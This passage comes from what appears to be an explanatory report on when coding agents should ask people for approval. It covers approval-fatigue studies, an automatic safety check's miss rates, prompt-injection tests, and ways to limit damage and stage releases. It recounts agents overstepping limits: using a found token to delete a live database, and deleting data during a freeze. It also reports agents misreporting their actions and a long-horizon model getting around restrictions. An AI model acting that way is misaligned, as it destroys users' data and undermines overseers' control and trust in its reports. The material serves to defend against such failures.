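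Together, the testers and the check would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%. Of these, the testers alone would have missed 800 and the check alone would have missed 6. To stop those 6, people would have to answer every request in every session.

Testers and the check also missed the same commands more often than chance would predict. Testers refused 6 (5%) of the 116 commands that the check missed, but would have refused about 17 if they had been as good at spotting these as they were at spotting the others. The commands that the check missed may have looked less alarming to people, which would make a person a poor backup for the check.

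Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the check's rate stayed the same. That fits approval fatigue, although testers who got through 50 requests may also have been the ones who clicked fastest. Fatigue explains only part of the problem, because testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even at the start. A team that only cuts the number of requests shouldn't expect people to catch most of the dangerous ones.

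The experiment has serious limits. A company was testing its own product and had a commercial interest in fewer interruptions. The testers had nothing of their own at stake, and a developer whose customer records were at risk might look harder. But the testers knew somebody was evaluating them, which could have made them more careful than usual. The commands were also clearly dangerous, so the 89% may not apply to a command that is harmful only because of what the user meant.

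These limits weaken the 13.6% as an estimate of how real developers behave. Still, the check's rate was 75 percentage points higher, so developers would have to be several times as vigilant in their own work to match it.

### What the company's usage data add

Anthropic also reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests but reject 39% of the plans it presents. The company takes the first figure as a sign that many people click without reading. The high approval rate could also mean that nearly all the requests are safe. If one request in 100 deserved a refusal, a perfect reviewer would approve 99%.

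The 39% suggests that users read plans and form an opinion, so a plan is a better place to ask for their judgement. It doesn't measure how well they spot danger, since they may reject a plan simply because they prefer another approach.

Anthropic also looked for serious harm in real sessions from May and June 2026. It studied sessions that its safety system had flagged for review, from users who had agreed to share their data. An AI model rated how severe any harm was and how clearly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

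These percentages are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on what the safety system flags. Suppose each setting had 10,000 sessions, 24 of which contained serious harm. If the system flagged 1,000 auto mode sessions and 381 manual ones, including every harmful session, the shares would be 2.4% and 6.3%, even though both settings were equally safe.

Users also chose their own settings. Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves, and those who follow this advice will do their most dangerous work with manual approval. The comparison would then make manual approval look worse than it is. It could also make manual approval look better than it is, if careful people prefer that setting.

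### What the automatic check misses

For the March test, Anthropic collected 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what an employee wanted. The check allowed 17% of them, or about nine. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. The cases came only from sessions where an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it later, so the test leaves out harm that nobody noticed.

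Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. An independent test that used deliberately ambiguous requests found a far higher miss rate. Anyone who relies on the check should therefore say exactly what the agent may delete, publish or overwrite.

A stricter check would miss less but interrupt more. The check makes a fast first pass and then reconsiders whatever that pass flags. The first pass alone missed 6.6% of the 52 cases and wrongly blocked 8.5% of 10,000 ordinary actions. Adding the second pass cut wrong blocks to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. A payments team might prefer the first pass alone for a live database and both passes for a test copy.

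Outside firms have also tested the check. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tried artificial attacks on it for two weeks, and Anthropic then strengthened it. The share of all the attacks that the check missed fell from 12% to 7%. Apollo had shared some of these attacks with Anthropic, but the check also improved on a set that Anthropic never saw.

Another firm, Trajectory Labs, tested prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as a web page. None of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded with permission checks switched off, so the models resisted nearly all the attacks on their own. The results for OpenAI's Codex are better evidence that an automatic check can help. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time when the agent had full access and 5.83% with Codex's automatic reviewer.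 Anthropic commissioned this test, and OpenAI has since updated its reviewer.

Anthropic says auto mode is "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review" of high-stakes systems, and it repeated the advice in August. This seems to conflict with an experiment in which human review added almost nothing. The conflict is smaller if "careful" review means an engineer spending ten minutes on one database change, because the experiment didn't test that.

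### Whether careful code reviewers also check actions

*From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu and colleagues' survey of 203 developers, suggests that many developers who read an agent's code closely don't read its permission requests closely. Of the 105 who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers. The difference could easily be due to chance, but the sample is too small to rule out a real one.

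The survey asked about seven types of action. Developers were least likely to skip careful review when an agent asked to read passwords and other sensitive files (21% often did) and most likely to skip it when an agent asked to use the internet or connected tools (36%). Those who compared the old and new versions of the code line by line were more careful with four of the seven types, including destructive commands. Only 20% of all respondents kept or examined a log of what their agents had done.

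Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to say they often approved some type of action without close review (70%, compared with 43% of those who knew of none). The gap remained after the researchers accounted for how often and how long people had used agents, so it doesn't seem to be fully explained by heavy users hearing of more problems and facing more requests. Developers who gave agents more independence also tended to check requests less, so the agents that do the most may be the least closely checked.

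Respondents described their own habits, and they weren't asked whether they had already allowed some commands in their settings. The 61% measures how common it is to approve actions without a close look. Some of those approvals will have been reasonable, since a familiar command doesn't always need close review.

### Approving less and interrupting more

Developers can also watch an agent and stop it when something looks wrong. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), based on usage up to early 2026, suggests that people rely more on this approach as they gain experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for users with about 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns (the stretches of work between the agent starting and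 stopping), compared with 5% for new users.

Anthropic's interpretation is that experienced users have moved from approving each step to letting the agent work and stepping in when it needs correcting. Manual approval was still the default at the time, so some of the change may instead come from people finding the setting they had always wanted. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more correction.

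Interrupting is useful when an agent is slowly going off course, but it offers little protection against a command that deletes a table in a second. People's reasons for interrupting also had little to do with danger. In 32% of cases they wanted to supply missing information or a correction, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Respondents to Wu and colleagues' survey likewise stepped in more often because the agent had misunderstood the task (65%) than because it was about to run a risky command (34%).

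The company also examined nearly a million actions by agents its customers had built. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible. This figure is rough, because an AI model rated the actions from limited context and an action that looks reversible may not be. If it is approximately right, a person who approves every action spends almost all of that effort on steps that can be undone.

Anthropic uses this to argue that regulators shouldn't require a person to approve every action, because the rule would slow work without necessarily making it safer. The company sells the agents that the rule would slow down. Its data do support the narrower point that experienced users move away from approving each step, and requiring approval wouldn't make them read the requests.

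### Requests that people can judge

People can refuse a harmful action only if the request lets them recognise it. A request to build the program looks routine, but Zhong and colleagues point out that the build command may run malicious code in a package, and that this code can read the developer's private keys. The developer sees the command but has to guess its effects.

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested whether better approval requests help. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent later asks to send the auditor a file called report.csv. The recipient is approved and the file name looks harmless, but the agent built the file from the full invoices. To refuse the request for the right reason, a person would need to know what happened several steps earlier.

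The researchers gave 80 volunteers one of four kinds of request. Each person judged 12 actions, half of them unsafe.

| What the request showed | Unsafe actions approved | Safe actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Also the user's original limits and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
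| The same facts, with the combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. The last step, which organised the same facts around the consequence, lowered unsafe approvals by an estimated 7.9 percentage points. The plausible range runs from a drop of 19.7 points to a rise of 3.8, so this step may have had no effect on unsafe approvals. It did seem to save some reading time compared with the full log.

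Asking people to approve fewer actions does not automatically improve their decisions either. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people who did not work in software supervise a simulated assistant. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond the task, such as reading private messages. People who were asked about every action blocked 59.6% of those seven. When an AI model handled some of the safe actions and passed on 10 requests, including all seven bad ones, people blocked 53.9% of the seven.

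A third group first set standing rules by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action. They saw about 11 requests on average but blocked only about 40% of the overreach. They had chosen "ask" for 81% of the rules, and when the assistant asked, they approved two-thirds of the actions that went beyond the task. Yan added people to this group after the random assignment had ended, so comparisons with it are less certain than the one between the first two groups.

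This is evidence that asking less often is not enough. The study is a limited test of fatigue, because participants saw only 18 requests in about ten minutes, far fewer than a developer might see in a day. Some participants may also have liked the extra help, since 88% of those who approved every action agreed to a call to the airport that they had not requested.

People refused far more bad requests in these two experiments than in Anthropic's.

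| Experiment | Bad requests | What people saw | Bad requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 per session, often among dozens | A command | 13.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues | 6 of 12 | A short description | 45.0% |
| Hossain and colleagues | 6 of 12 | Limits, history and consequence | 75.8% |
| Yan | 7 of 18 | A plain description | 59.6% |

The wording, the people and the share of bad requests all differed. Someone who sees a bad request every few minutes has reason to keep checking. Bad requests are rare in real work, so the refusal rates in the last three rows are probably higher than they would be in practice. A team can still use them as tentative evidence about wording.

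### When to ask a person

A request is worth making when the harm it is likely to prevent exceeds the cost of the interruption:

*q* × *r* × *L* > *c*

Here *q* is the chance that the action is harmful, *r* is the share of harmful actions that the person would refuse, *L* is the loss from one harmful action, and *c* is the cost of asking. In an invented example, the shop writes good requests and people read them, so *r* is 50%. Each request costs $2 of a developer's time. The last column assumes that an automatic check has already stopped 89% of the harmful actions.

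| Action | Chance of harm | Loss | Saving per request, no check | Saving per request after a check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running the tests | 1 in 100,000 | $1,000 | Under $0.01 | Under $0.01 |
| Installing a new package | 1 in 2,000 | $10,000 | $2.50 | $0.28 |
| Rewriting addresses in the live database | 1 in 200 | $50,000 | $125 | $13.75 |

Asking for approval is never worthwhile for the tests, and is worthwhile for the package only if there is no automatic check. For the live database, it is worthwhile with or without the check, but only as long as the person pays attention. If people refused just 5% of what the check let through, as the testers did, the request would save about $1.38 and cost $2. Every unnecessary request about tests or packages makes people more likely to stop paying attention.

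The shop should therefore have the agent ask about a few things and let the automatic check handle the rest. The first is the plan, which the agent should submit for approval before it starts. One answer covers many later steps and, as with the refund rule, can correct a misunderstanding before it reaches the code. The agent should ask again before departing from the plan, or if the instructions could mean two things. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 57% of developers wanted a pause when instructions were ambiguous, and 65% wanted one before changes to critical or security-sensitive code.

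The other occasion for approval is a step that nobody can undo, such as deleting live records, sending e-mails to customers, publishing private code or paying out money. An agent may misjudge whether a step is reversible, so the team should list these steps in advance. Restricting the agent's access and keeping backups can shorten the list.

A request for approval should state the action's effect in ordinary words. The developer on duty learns almost nothing from "Run the address script?" A better version would read: "This will replace 41,000 delivery addresses in the live database. You asked for corrections to today's 12 orders. Changes made since the 2 a.m. backup cannot be restored." Even somebody who has never seen the script can then easily see the mismatch between 12 and 41,000.

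The software around the agent should take these numbers from the database and the user's own message, because an agent that has misunderstood the task will also describe it wrongly. The approval should apply only to the exact command the developer saw, so the agent has to ask again if it changes the command.

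## Limiting the damage of errors that get through

Some harmful commands will run despite reviews and approvals. The damage then depends on what the agent can reach and what people can undo. Restricting the agent's access and making its actions easier to reverse mostly lower *c* in the expected-loss formula, the average cost of a wrong decision that nobody stops or reverses in time. PocketOS, a small software company, had few such protections in April 2026, when a coding agent deleted its live database.

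### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for reservations, payments and customer records. It kept its data on the cloud platform Railway. On Friday, April 24, an agent in the code editor Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system for trying out changes. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, by PocketOS founder Crane, is the fullest account of what followed.

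1. The agent's login details for a service did not match, which blocked its task.
2. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage on Railway.
3. To do so it needed a token, a key that lets a program send requests to a service. It found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created this token for adding and removing web domains.
4. It sent Railway a single request to delete the volume, which held the production database, the live one that customers used.
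5. Railway deleted the volume at once, and the backups disappeared with it. The whole deletion took nine seconds.

The newest backup Crane could still use was three months old. The next morning, people arrived to collect rental cars from firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping his customers rebuild reservations from payment histories, calendars and confirmation e-mails.

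| Missing barrier | What happened without it | What it could have changed |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow token | A token meant for web domains could delete databases | Railway would have refused the request |
| Separate environments | Work in staging could affect live data | The mistake would have stayed in staging |
| Confirmation | Railway deleted the volume without asking anyone | A person could have noticed that the volume was live |
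| Independent backups | One request removed the data and the backups | PocketOS could have restored a recent copy itself |

Most details come from Crane, who based his explanation of the agent's reasons on text it generated when he asked why it had deleted the data. Futurism therefore calls his account not wholly reliable. However, Abdelwahab's article for Railway, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirms the main steps: the agent found a token with access to the whole account, and one request deleted the volume immediately.

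Crane wrote that every Railway token had full permissions, but Abdelwahab says that narrower tokens existed and that Railway had not made the choice obvious. Crane also believed that the backups had been deleted with the volume. Abdelwahab says the deletion made them look unavailable, and that Railway keeps further copies off-site for disasters.

Press reports add other contradictions. Business Today's *It took 9 seconds* (2026) reports that PocketOS gave the agent access and that the agent misread an instruction to clean up unused resources. Crane's post contains neither claim, and according to Information Age, he told critics, "Didn't give it access, it found it".

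PocketOS got its data back two days after the deletion. *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (Leib, 2026) reports that Railway restored it within 30 minutes of Railway's chief executive stepping in. *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) says the data was recovered "apparently in full". Techzine reported that PocketOS could not fully recover its recent data, but Crane and Railway both say the data was restored, so that report was probably outdated or wrong.

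Other customers may not be able to count on such a rescue. Eleven days earlier, another Railway customer had deleted the wrong volume with the same kind of request (antjanlaban, 2026, *Postgress volume lost*). A Railway employee replied that the deletion was permanent. The customer's post mentions no AI agent, so the lack of a delay may have been as dangerous for people as for agents.

### Similar cases and what they have in common

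In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing an agent from Replit, a platform for building and hosting programs. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent deleted a live database during a freeze on changes, erasing records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. Lemkin recovered the data by restoring an earlier version, which the agent had told him was impossible. Replit responded by separating development databases from live ones. It later began keeping deleted databases for seven days (Replit, 2025).

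A year later, a developer connected Claude Opus 5 directly to the live database of a personal website. Antipov (2026) describes in *База данных уничтожена. Виноват я* (Russian for "The database is destroyed. I am to blame") how the agent ran a tool that compares database designs and gave it the live database as scratch space. The tool empties its scratch space before each use, so it cleared all 22 tables. The developer could restore most of the content from backups and other sources.

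In September 2026, another developer claimed that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files in 103 seconds. TechRadar's *Do not let programs run commands on your machine* traces this claim to a Reddit post that no longer exists. The agent was rebuilding a test environment that contained Windows junctions, which are pointers to folders elsewhere. According to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*, the agent treated the pointers as ordinary folders and deleted the live files behind them.

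| Case | How the agent reached live data | What people recovered |
|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | A token with access to the whole account | The data, after two days |
| Replit | A development agent could change the live database | The data, by restoring an earlier version |
| Personal website | A direct connection to the live database | Most of the content |
| 48,000 files | Pointers that led out of the test environment | Not the project's file history, which had no remote backup |

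In all four cases, an agent doing development or test work could reach live data. The outcome depended mainly on whether a usable copy of the data existed elsewhere. It is harder to tell how often a missing confirmation was the cause, because the reports contain less detail about what each agent had to ask permission for.

### Why incidents give no rate

A list of incidents can't show how often agents cause harm, because it doesn't include the number of times they worked without causing any. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) contains 487 records of events disclosed between 2022 and 2026. If those came from a million agent sessions, the rate would be about one in 2,000, and if they came from a billion, about one in two million. The registry also includes attacks that researchers demonstrated without harming anyone, though it labels them separately.

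Lists can also record the outcome wrongly. OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), a partly AI-generated entry, reports permanent data loss, although Lemkin recovered the data. The cause may be disputed too. Internal Amazon documents initially listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in a series of outages, according to press reports cited in Nolan's *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (2026). Amazon says only one of the incidents involved AI, and that its systems let a user error have a broader impact than it should have.

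Incidents are more useful for learning how things go wrong. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) analyses 547 confirmed failures from public issue lists and finds that the most consequential ones happened during ordinary tasks, without any attacker. The four cases above fit this pattern.

Controlled tests do give rates, but mostly for less serious violations. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), agents changed unrelated files in up to 21.5% of file management tasks. They altered the environment without permission, for example by installing packages, in up to 53% of system tasks. These figures are the highest for each kind of violation, and an unwanted package is usually much less harmful than a lost database.

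### Limiting what an agent can reach

Under the principle of **least privilege**, each person or program gets only the access that its task requires. An agent writing the online shop's refund rule needs the payments code and the tests, but not the key to the live payment system. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) points out that a language model can carry out many different functions, so nobody can write one fixed list in advance of the access it will need. If the list leaves out something the agent needs, the agent gets stuck and a developer has to extend it, but a list that allows too much offers little protection.

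Restricting the token an agent receives is also not enough, because the PocketOS agent used a token that nobody had given it. The team has to remove other tokens from every file the agent can read, or use tokens that expire within minutes.

An **isolated workspace** is a separate machine, or a sealed-off part of one, with its own test data and its own keys. The agent can delete everything in it without affecting customers. But somebody has to maintain the workspace, and test data may not reveal a fault that occurs only with real orders. Copying in real orders makes the tests more realistic but exposes customers if the agent leaks those orders. The September case shows that a separate folder is not isolated if it contains pointers to live files.

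**Rate limits** restrict how much an agent can do before it has to stop. The September agent deleted about 470 files a second, so a limit of 100 deletions would have saved more than 48,000 files. The limit should count the files or records affected, not the requests, because PocketOS lost everything to one request. **Spending limits** restrict how much money an agent can spend, for example when it keeps renting servers. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR*, agents used resources unnecessarily in up to 35% of coding tasks.

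Both kinds of limit also interrupt legitimate work. An agent that has to correct 5,000 product descriptions will stop at 100, and a strict spending limit could take the shop offline on its busiest day. The shop could apply the spending limit to the agent's workspace but not to the live servers.

### Making actions reversible

With **delayed deletion**, the system hides data at first and destroys it later. Railway already waited 48 hours before destroying a volume deleted through its website. Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) extends the delay to deletions requested by programs, and Abdelwahab says the delay now covers backups too.

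The delay uses extra storage, and it means the shop keeps personal data for longer after a customer asks for it to be erased. It helps only if somebody notices the error in time. A 48-hour delay that starts on Friday evening ends on Sunday evening, possibly before anyone is back at work. The delay also doesn't protect data that an agent overwrites, and overwriting was the most common kind of damage in the reports Zhong and colleagues collected.

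**Backups** protect against both deletion and overwriting, but only if the agent cannot reach them. The shop could keep them in a separate account, with a key that isn't stored on any developer's machine, and in storage that blocks all deletions for 30 days. Among the reports where Zhong and colleagues could tell how much users recovered, 23% described a total loss and 17% a partial one.

How often the shop makes a backup determines how much it can lose. If it takes 50 orders an hour, it can lose up to 1,200 orders with daily backups and up to 50 with hourly ones. How long the shop keeps each copy also matters. Railway's *Backups* lists limits of six days for daily copies, 27 days for weekly ones and 89 days for monthly ones. If an agent damages delivery addresses and nobody notices for ten days, every daily copy will contain the damage, and the shop will have to restore a weekly or monthly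 copy made before it happened.

People also need to practise restoring data. *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected*, by an anonymous Railway customer, describes a failed attempt to recover a deleted development database that the system had kept. A trial restoration every few months takes staff time, but a team that skips it may discover such a problem only after losing live data.

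**Action logs** show which records an agent changed and therefore what to restore, though they don't prevent errors by themselves. The system should write them where the agent cannot edit them. Asking the agent is a poor substitute, since Lemkin might have given up on his data if he had believed its answer. Logs take up space and may contain passwords or customer details, so the shop must restrict who can read them.

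### Written instructions and enforced limits

Crane says that his agent's instructions forbade destructive commands unless the user asked for them. Lemkin had told his agent not to proceed without approval. More than 60,000 public projects contain instruction files for agents, according to a count cited in *ContextCov* (2026). The paper explains that an agent may break a clear rule when nearby code suggests something else, or when the rule is a small part of a very long text. *From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) calls such rules "Pretty Please" requests and advises against relying on them where a system could enforce the limit.

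Including the rules in an agent's instructions reduces violations. In *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026), agents broke company policy in 95.3% of risky cases without the rules and in 40.7% with them. With the rules, the rate ranged from about 25% to 85%, depending on the model. The test was hard because the agents could not see some of the facts they needed to apply the rules.

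*Subjects, Not Authors* (2026) cites a direct comparison between instructions and enforcement. Agents made unauthorised tool calls at rates of 48.5% to 68.5% when only instructions restrained them, and 4% to 37% when the instructions listed the permitted tools. The rate was zero when a filter hid the forbidden tools.

That zero applies only to requests that pass through the filter. The PocketOS agent sent its request straight to Railway, so a filter on its list of tools might not have stopped it. *ActPlane* (2026) describes a stricter approach, in which the operating system checks what the agent and any scripts it starts actually do. It can block a step, such as saving changes before running the tests, and return the reason. But checks on a developer's computer may not detect what a request will do on somebody else's server. The service that receives the request therefore has to enforce limits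 too, which is why the scope of a token matters.

Instructions are still useful for judgements that a system cannot easily check, such as whether code is simple enough. They can also make rare harm less likely. *Subjects, Not Authors* mentions an evaluation in which a product's normal instructions and surrounding software cut an agent's tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. For anything that must never happen, teams should use enforced limits.

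### What a staged release saves

A faulty program can do harm even if the agent that wrote it never touched live data. A staged release limits this harm, and its effect is easy to estimate:

Exposure = users who have the faulty version × minutes until the team reverses it

Suppose the shop releases a faulty address page to all 100,000 users and takes 40 minutes to find and reverse the fault. The exposure is 4 million user-minutes. If the shop releases the page to 1% of users first and still takes 40 minutes, the exposure is 40,000 user-minutes.

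The hundredfold reduction assumes that the shop notices the fault equally fast, but a small group of users produces failures more slowly. Suppose the alarm goes off after a fixed number of failures, which takes 2 minutes when all users have the new version and 200 minutes when 1% do. People then need 38 minutes to restore the old version, while an automatic rollback needs 3.

| Release | Minutes until reversal | Exposure in user-minutes |
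|---|---|---|
| All users, people restore the old version | 40 | 4,000,000 |
| All users, automatic rollback | 5 | 500,000 |
| 1% of users, people restore the old version | 238 | 238,000 |
| 1% of users, automatic rollback | 203 | 203,000 |

The staged release now reduces exposure by a factor of about 17. Automatic rollback makes a large difference when everyone has the faulty version, but it adds little when only 1% of users have it, because most of the exposure time then passes before the alarm.

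Staged release also delays good changes. If the new version closes a security hole, 99% of users stay vulnerable while the shop watches the first 1%. The shop has to run two versions at once, and an automatic rollback may reverse a sound release because of an unrelated problem, such as a failure at the payment provider.

### Lost data and leaked secrets

The exposure formula works for faults that stop doing harm once the old version is back, such as a page that fails to load, but it understates the harm of lost data. If a fault deletes all the orders of a shop with 100,000 users in nine seconds, the exposure is 15,000 user-minutes, less than for the faulty page that reached only 1% of users for 40 minutes. But the orders are still missing after the nine seconds. A staged release may not limit the loss, because a new version that serves 1% of users often works with the same database as the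 old one and could delete everybody's orders.

The cost of lost data is better estimated as the number of records that backups can't restore times the cost of rebuilding each one. With daily backups and 50 orders an hour, the shop would lose 600 orders on average. If reconstructing an order from payment records and e-mails takes $15 of staff time, rebuilding them all would cost $9,000. Hourly backups would reduce the average loss to 25 orders, or $375. These figures leave out the business lost when customers go elsewhere.

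The harm from a leaked secret does not depend much on how many users saw it or for how long. If a faulty page shows the shop's payment key to one visitor for one second, that visitor can copy it. Restoring the old page does not undo the leak, so the shop has to cancel the key and find out what anyone did with it in the meantime. If the page leaks a customer's home address, the shop has no way to cancel it.

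### When these measures can replace approval

A person's approval adds little if a mistake can affect only a small area, the team will notice it in time, and somebody can undo all of it. For example, an agent in an isolated workspace can install packages and delete test files without asking. An agent could also release a new page layout to 1% of users if the system restores the old one when errors rise.

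A person still has to approve an action in advance if it can't easily be reversed or if monitoring may not catch a mistake quickly. For example, an agent should need approval before it e-mails every customer or pays out money. A refund rule that pays some customers too much is reversible in principle, but it may cause no software errors and few complaints, so automatic monitoring could miss it for months. The product owner has to approve that rule because someone must judge whether the rule itself is right.

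A person also has to approve changes to the limits themselves. An agent that can widen its own access, shorten how long backups are kept or switch off the logs can remove the protections that made it safe to let it work alone.

Actions that nobody can undo should have enforced limits as well as approval, because people approve many harmful commands. The approval also has to come from a person. A box that asks the user to type "DELETE" is a weak barrier if the agent can type it too, so Crane proposes confirming through a separate channel, such as a text message or an email. This works only if the agent has no access to the phone or the mailbox.

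## Raising or lowering the level on the evidence

Once a team has limited the damage an agent can do, it still has to decide when to give the agent more or less freedom. Feldt and colleagues advised companies that are new to an AI technology to start at low levels of automation and at the process point, where a mistake doesn't go directly into the source code, and to move up as they gain experience. They did not say what that experience has to show. A year without an accident may mean that the tool is safe, that it did little work, or that nobody noticed the harm.

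### A trial in which the tool only suggests

Suppose the online shop wants to move its package-updating tool from level 4 (recommending updates) to level 7 (applying them). It could run a trial in five steps.

1. Choose one narrow class of task, such as small updates to packages that the payment page doesn't use.
2. Record what the tool would do with each update before anyone decides.
3. Have a developer decide without seeing the tool's answer, because people who see a recommendation tend to agree with it.
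4. Have a second person examine every disagreement, and watch the installed updates for several weeks to see which ones cause trouble.
5. If the results are good enough, raise the level for that class only.

Before the trial starts, the shop should decide what results count as a pass and what later results would make it lower the level again. Otherwise, people who want the tool can adjust the standard to fit the outcome.

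An invented trial of 300 updates might end like this.

| | Developer installs | Developer refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Tool would install | 262 | 8 |
| Tool would refuse | 12 | 18 |

The tool and the developer agree on 280 updates, or 93%, but what the second person finds in the other 20 matters more. Suppose five of the eight updates that only the tool would install are faulty, and so are two of the 12 that only the developer installed. If any of the tool's five faulty updates would have taken the shop offline, the tool should stay at level 4 or pass an automatic check first. The 262 updates that both would install may also contain faults that both missed, so the shop has to keep watching them.

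This method suits single decisions, but a coding agent's second step depends on the result of its first. The shop therefore has to let the agent do the whole job in an isolated workspace and then compare the finished work. Like any action log, the records need protection. In the working sessions that Khan and Kumar K S studied, 1,326 log entries contained text that looked like a password or key.

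### Which measures show harm

Four measures are close enough to harm to guide the decision.

| Measure | What to count | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Escaped defects, by severity | Faults that reached customers, per 1,000 changes | Some take weeks to appear, so recent changes look safer than they are |
| Reversals | Changes and actions that the team undid | Leaves out faults that the team repaired with new code |
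| Out-of-scope actions | Attempts to use files, records or services outside the task, even if they failed or did no harm | Depends on how precisely the team defined the task |
| Time to recovery | Minutes from the start of a fault until the service works and the data are correct | An average can hide one very long failure |

Out-of-scope actions are probably the best early warning, because they happen more often than serious harm.

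Acceptance rate is easier to collect but much less useful. Shukla and colleagues designed Hedwig to ask fewer questions once a developer has approved at least 90% of its past actions. The testers in Anthropic's experiment approved 86% of clearly dangerous commands, so a tool that proposed only such commands would have come close to Hedwig's 90% threshold.

Output volume is also a misleading measure, because a tool that no longer waits for approval produces more even if quality falls. A team that uses volume to justify a higher level of automation is measuring the effect of its own decision to raise the level.

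Even a sensible measure can change when the agent hasn't. Khan and Kumar K S counted how often an agent edited code and then handed control back without checking its last edit. They found this in 42.1% of code-editing episodes with the first version of their counting program and 25.1% with the fourth, because they had learned to recognise more kinds of check, such as opening the edited page in a browser. After correcting for the program's remaining errors, they estimated 23.4%, with a plausible range of 17.1% to 35.7%. A team that improved its counting halfway through a trial might think that the agent had improved.

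### How many clean runs are enough

If a tool does harm with probability *p* in each run, the chance of *n* clean runs in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance drops to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, or *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. The last column shows how long the shop would need at 600 updates a year.

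| Clean runs | Harm rate they support, with 95% confidence | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | Under 10% | 18 days |
| 300 | Under 1% | 6 months |
| 3,000 | Under 0.1% | 5 years |

The true rate may be far below the bound, but the trial can't show that. One harmful event in 300 runs raises the bound from 1% to about 1.6%. A team that wants more certainty can use the formula in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* for any confidence level. At 99% confidence, the 3 in the rule of three becomes 4.6, so the bound after 300 runs with no harmful events is about 1.5% instead of 1%.

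The value of a clean run as evidence also depends on whether the team would have noticed harm. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises asking how thoroughly and for how long a study looked for side effects before trusting a count of zero. If the shop would notice only half of all harmful updates, the upper bound on the rate of harmful updates doubles, so 300 apparently clean runs support a bound of 2% instead of 1%.

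The formula assumes that the runs are independent. If the agent repeats ten tasks 30 times each, the 300 runs show only how it handles those ten tasks. The formula also fails if the team restarts the count after every failure. A tool that does harm in 1% of runs has only about a 5% chance of completing 300 clean runs on the first attempt. With enough restarts it will eventually do so, so the team has to count the failures too.

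### When old evidence stops applying

Three thousand clean updates are evidence about only one version of a model. When the provider replaces that version, the shop starts counting again from zero, but it can gather evidence faster by running the new version on saved tasks.

A new version of a model can improve at its work but become more likely to exceed its limits, and a team that measures only finished work would miss the added risk. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that internal tests found the model had improved at complex tasks but was more likely to exceed what the user had authorised. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* adds that it had become less likely to give up on hard tasks.

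Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that in some tests the model also did not accurately disclose what it had done. That would be a particular problem at level 7, where people rely on the tool's report to find mistakes. The press reports give no failure rates, so the size of the decline is unclear.

A new kind of task also needs its own count, because clean package updates are almost no evidence about changes to a live database, and success on short tasks may not carry over to long ones. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for very long periods, which the company gave to a limited group of its own staff. Earlier models had usually stopped when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying and sometimes got around it. OpenAI's existing tests had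 not revealed this behaviour, partly because each step could look acceptable while the whole sequence led to something nobody would have approved.

OpenAI paused access to the model. It wrote new tests based on the failures, trained the model to remember instructions during long sessions, and added a monitor that examines the whole session and can pause it. When it recreated a small number of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. It restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks.

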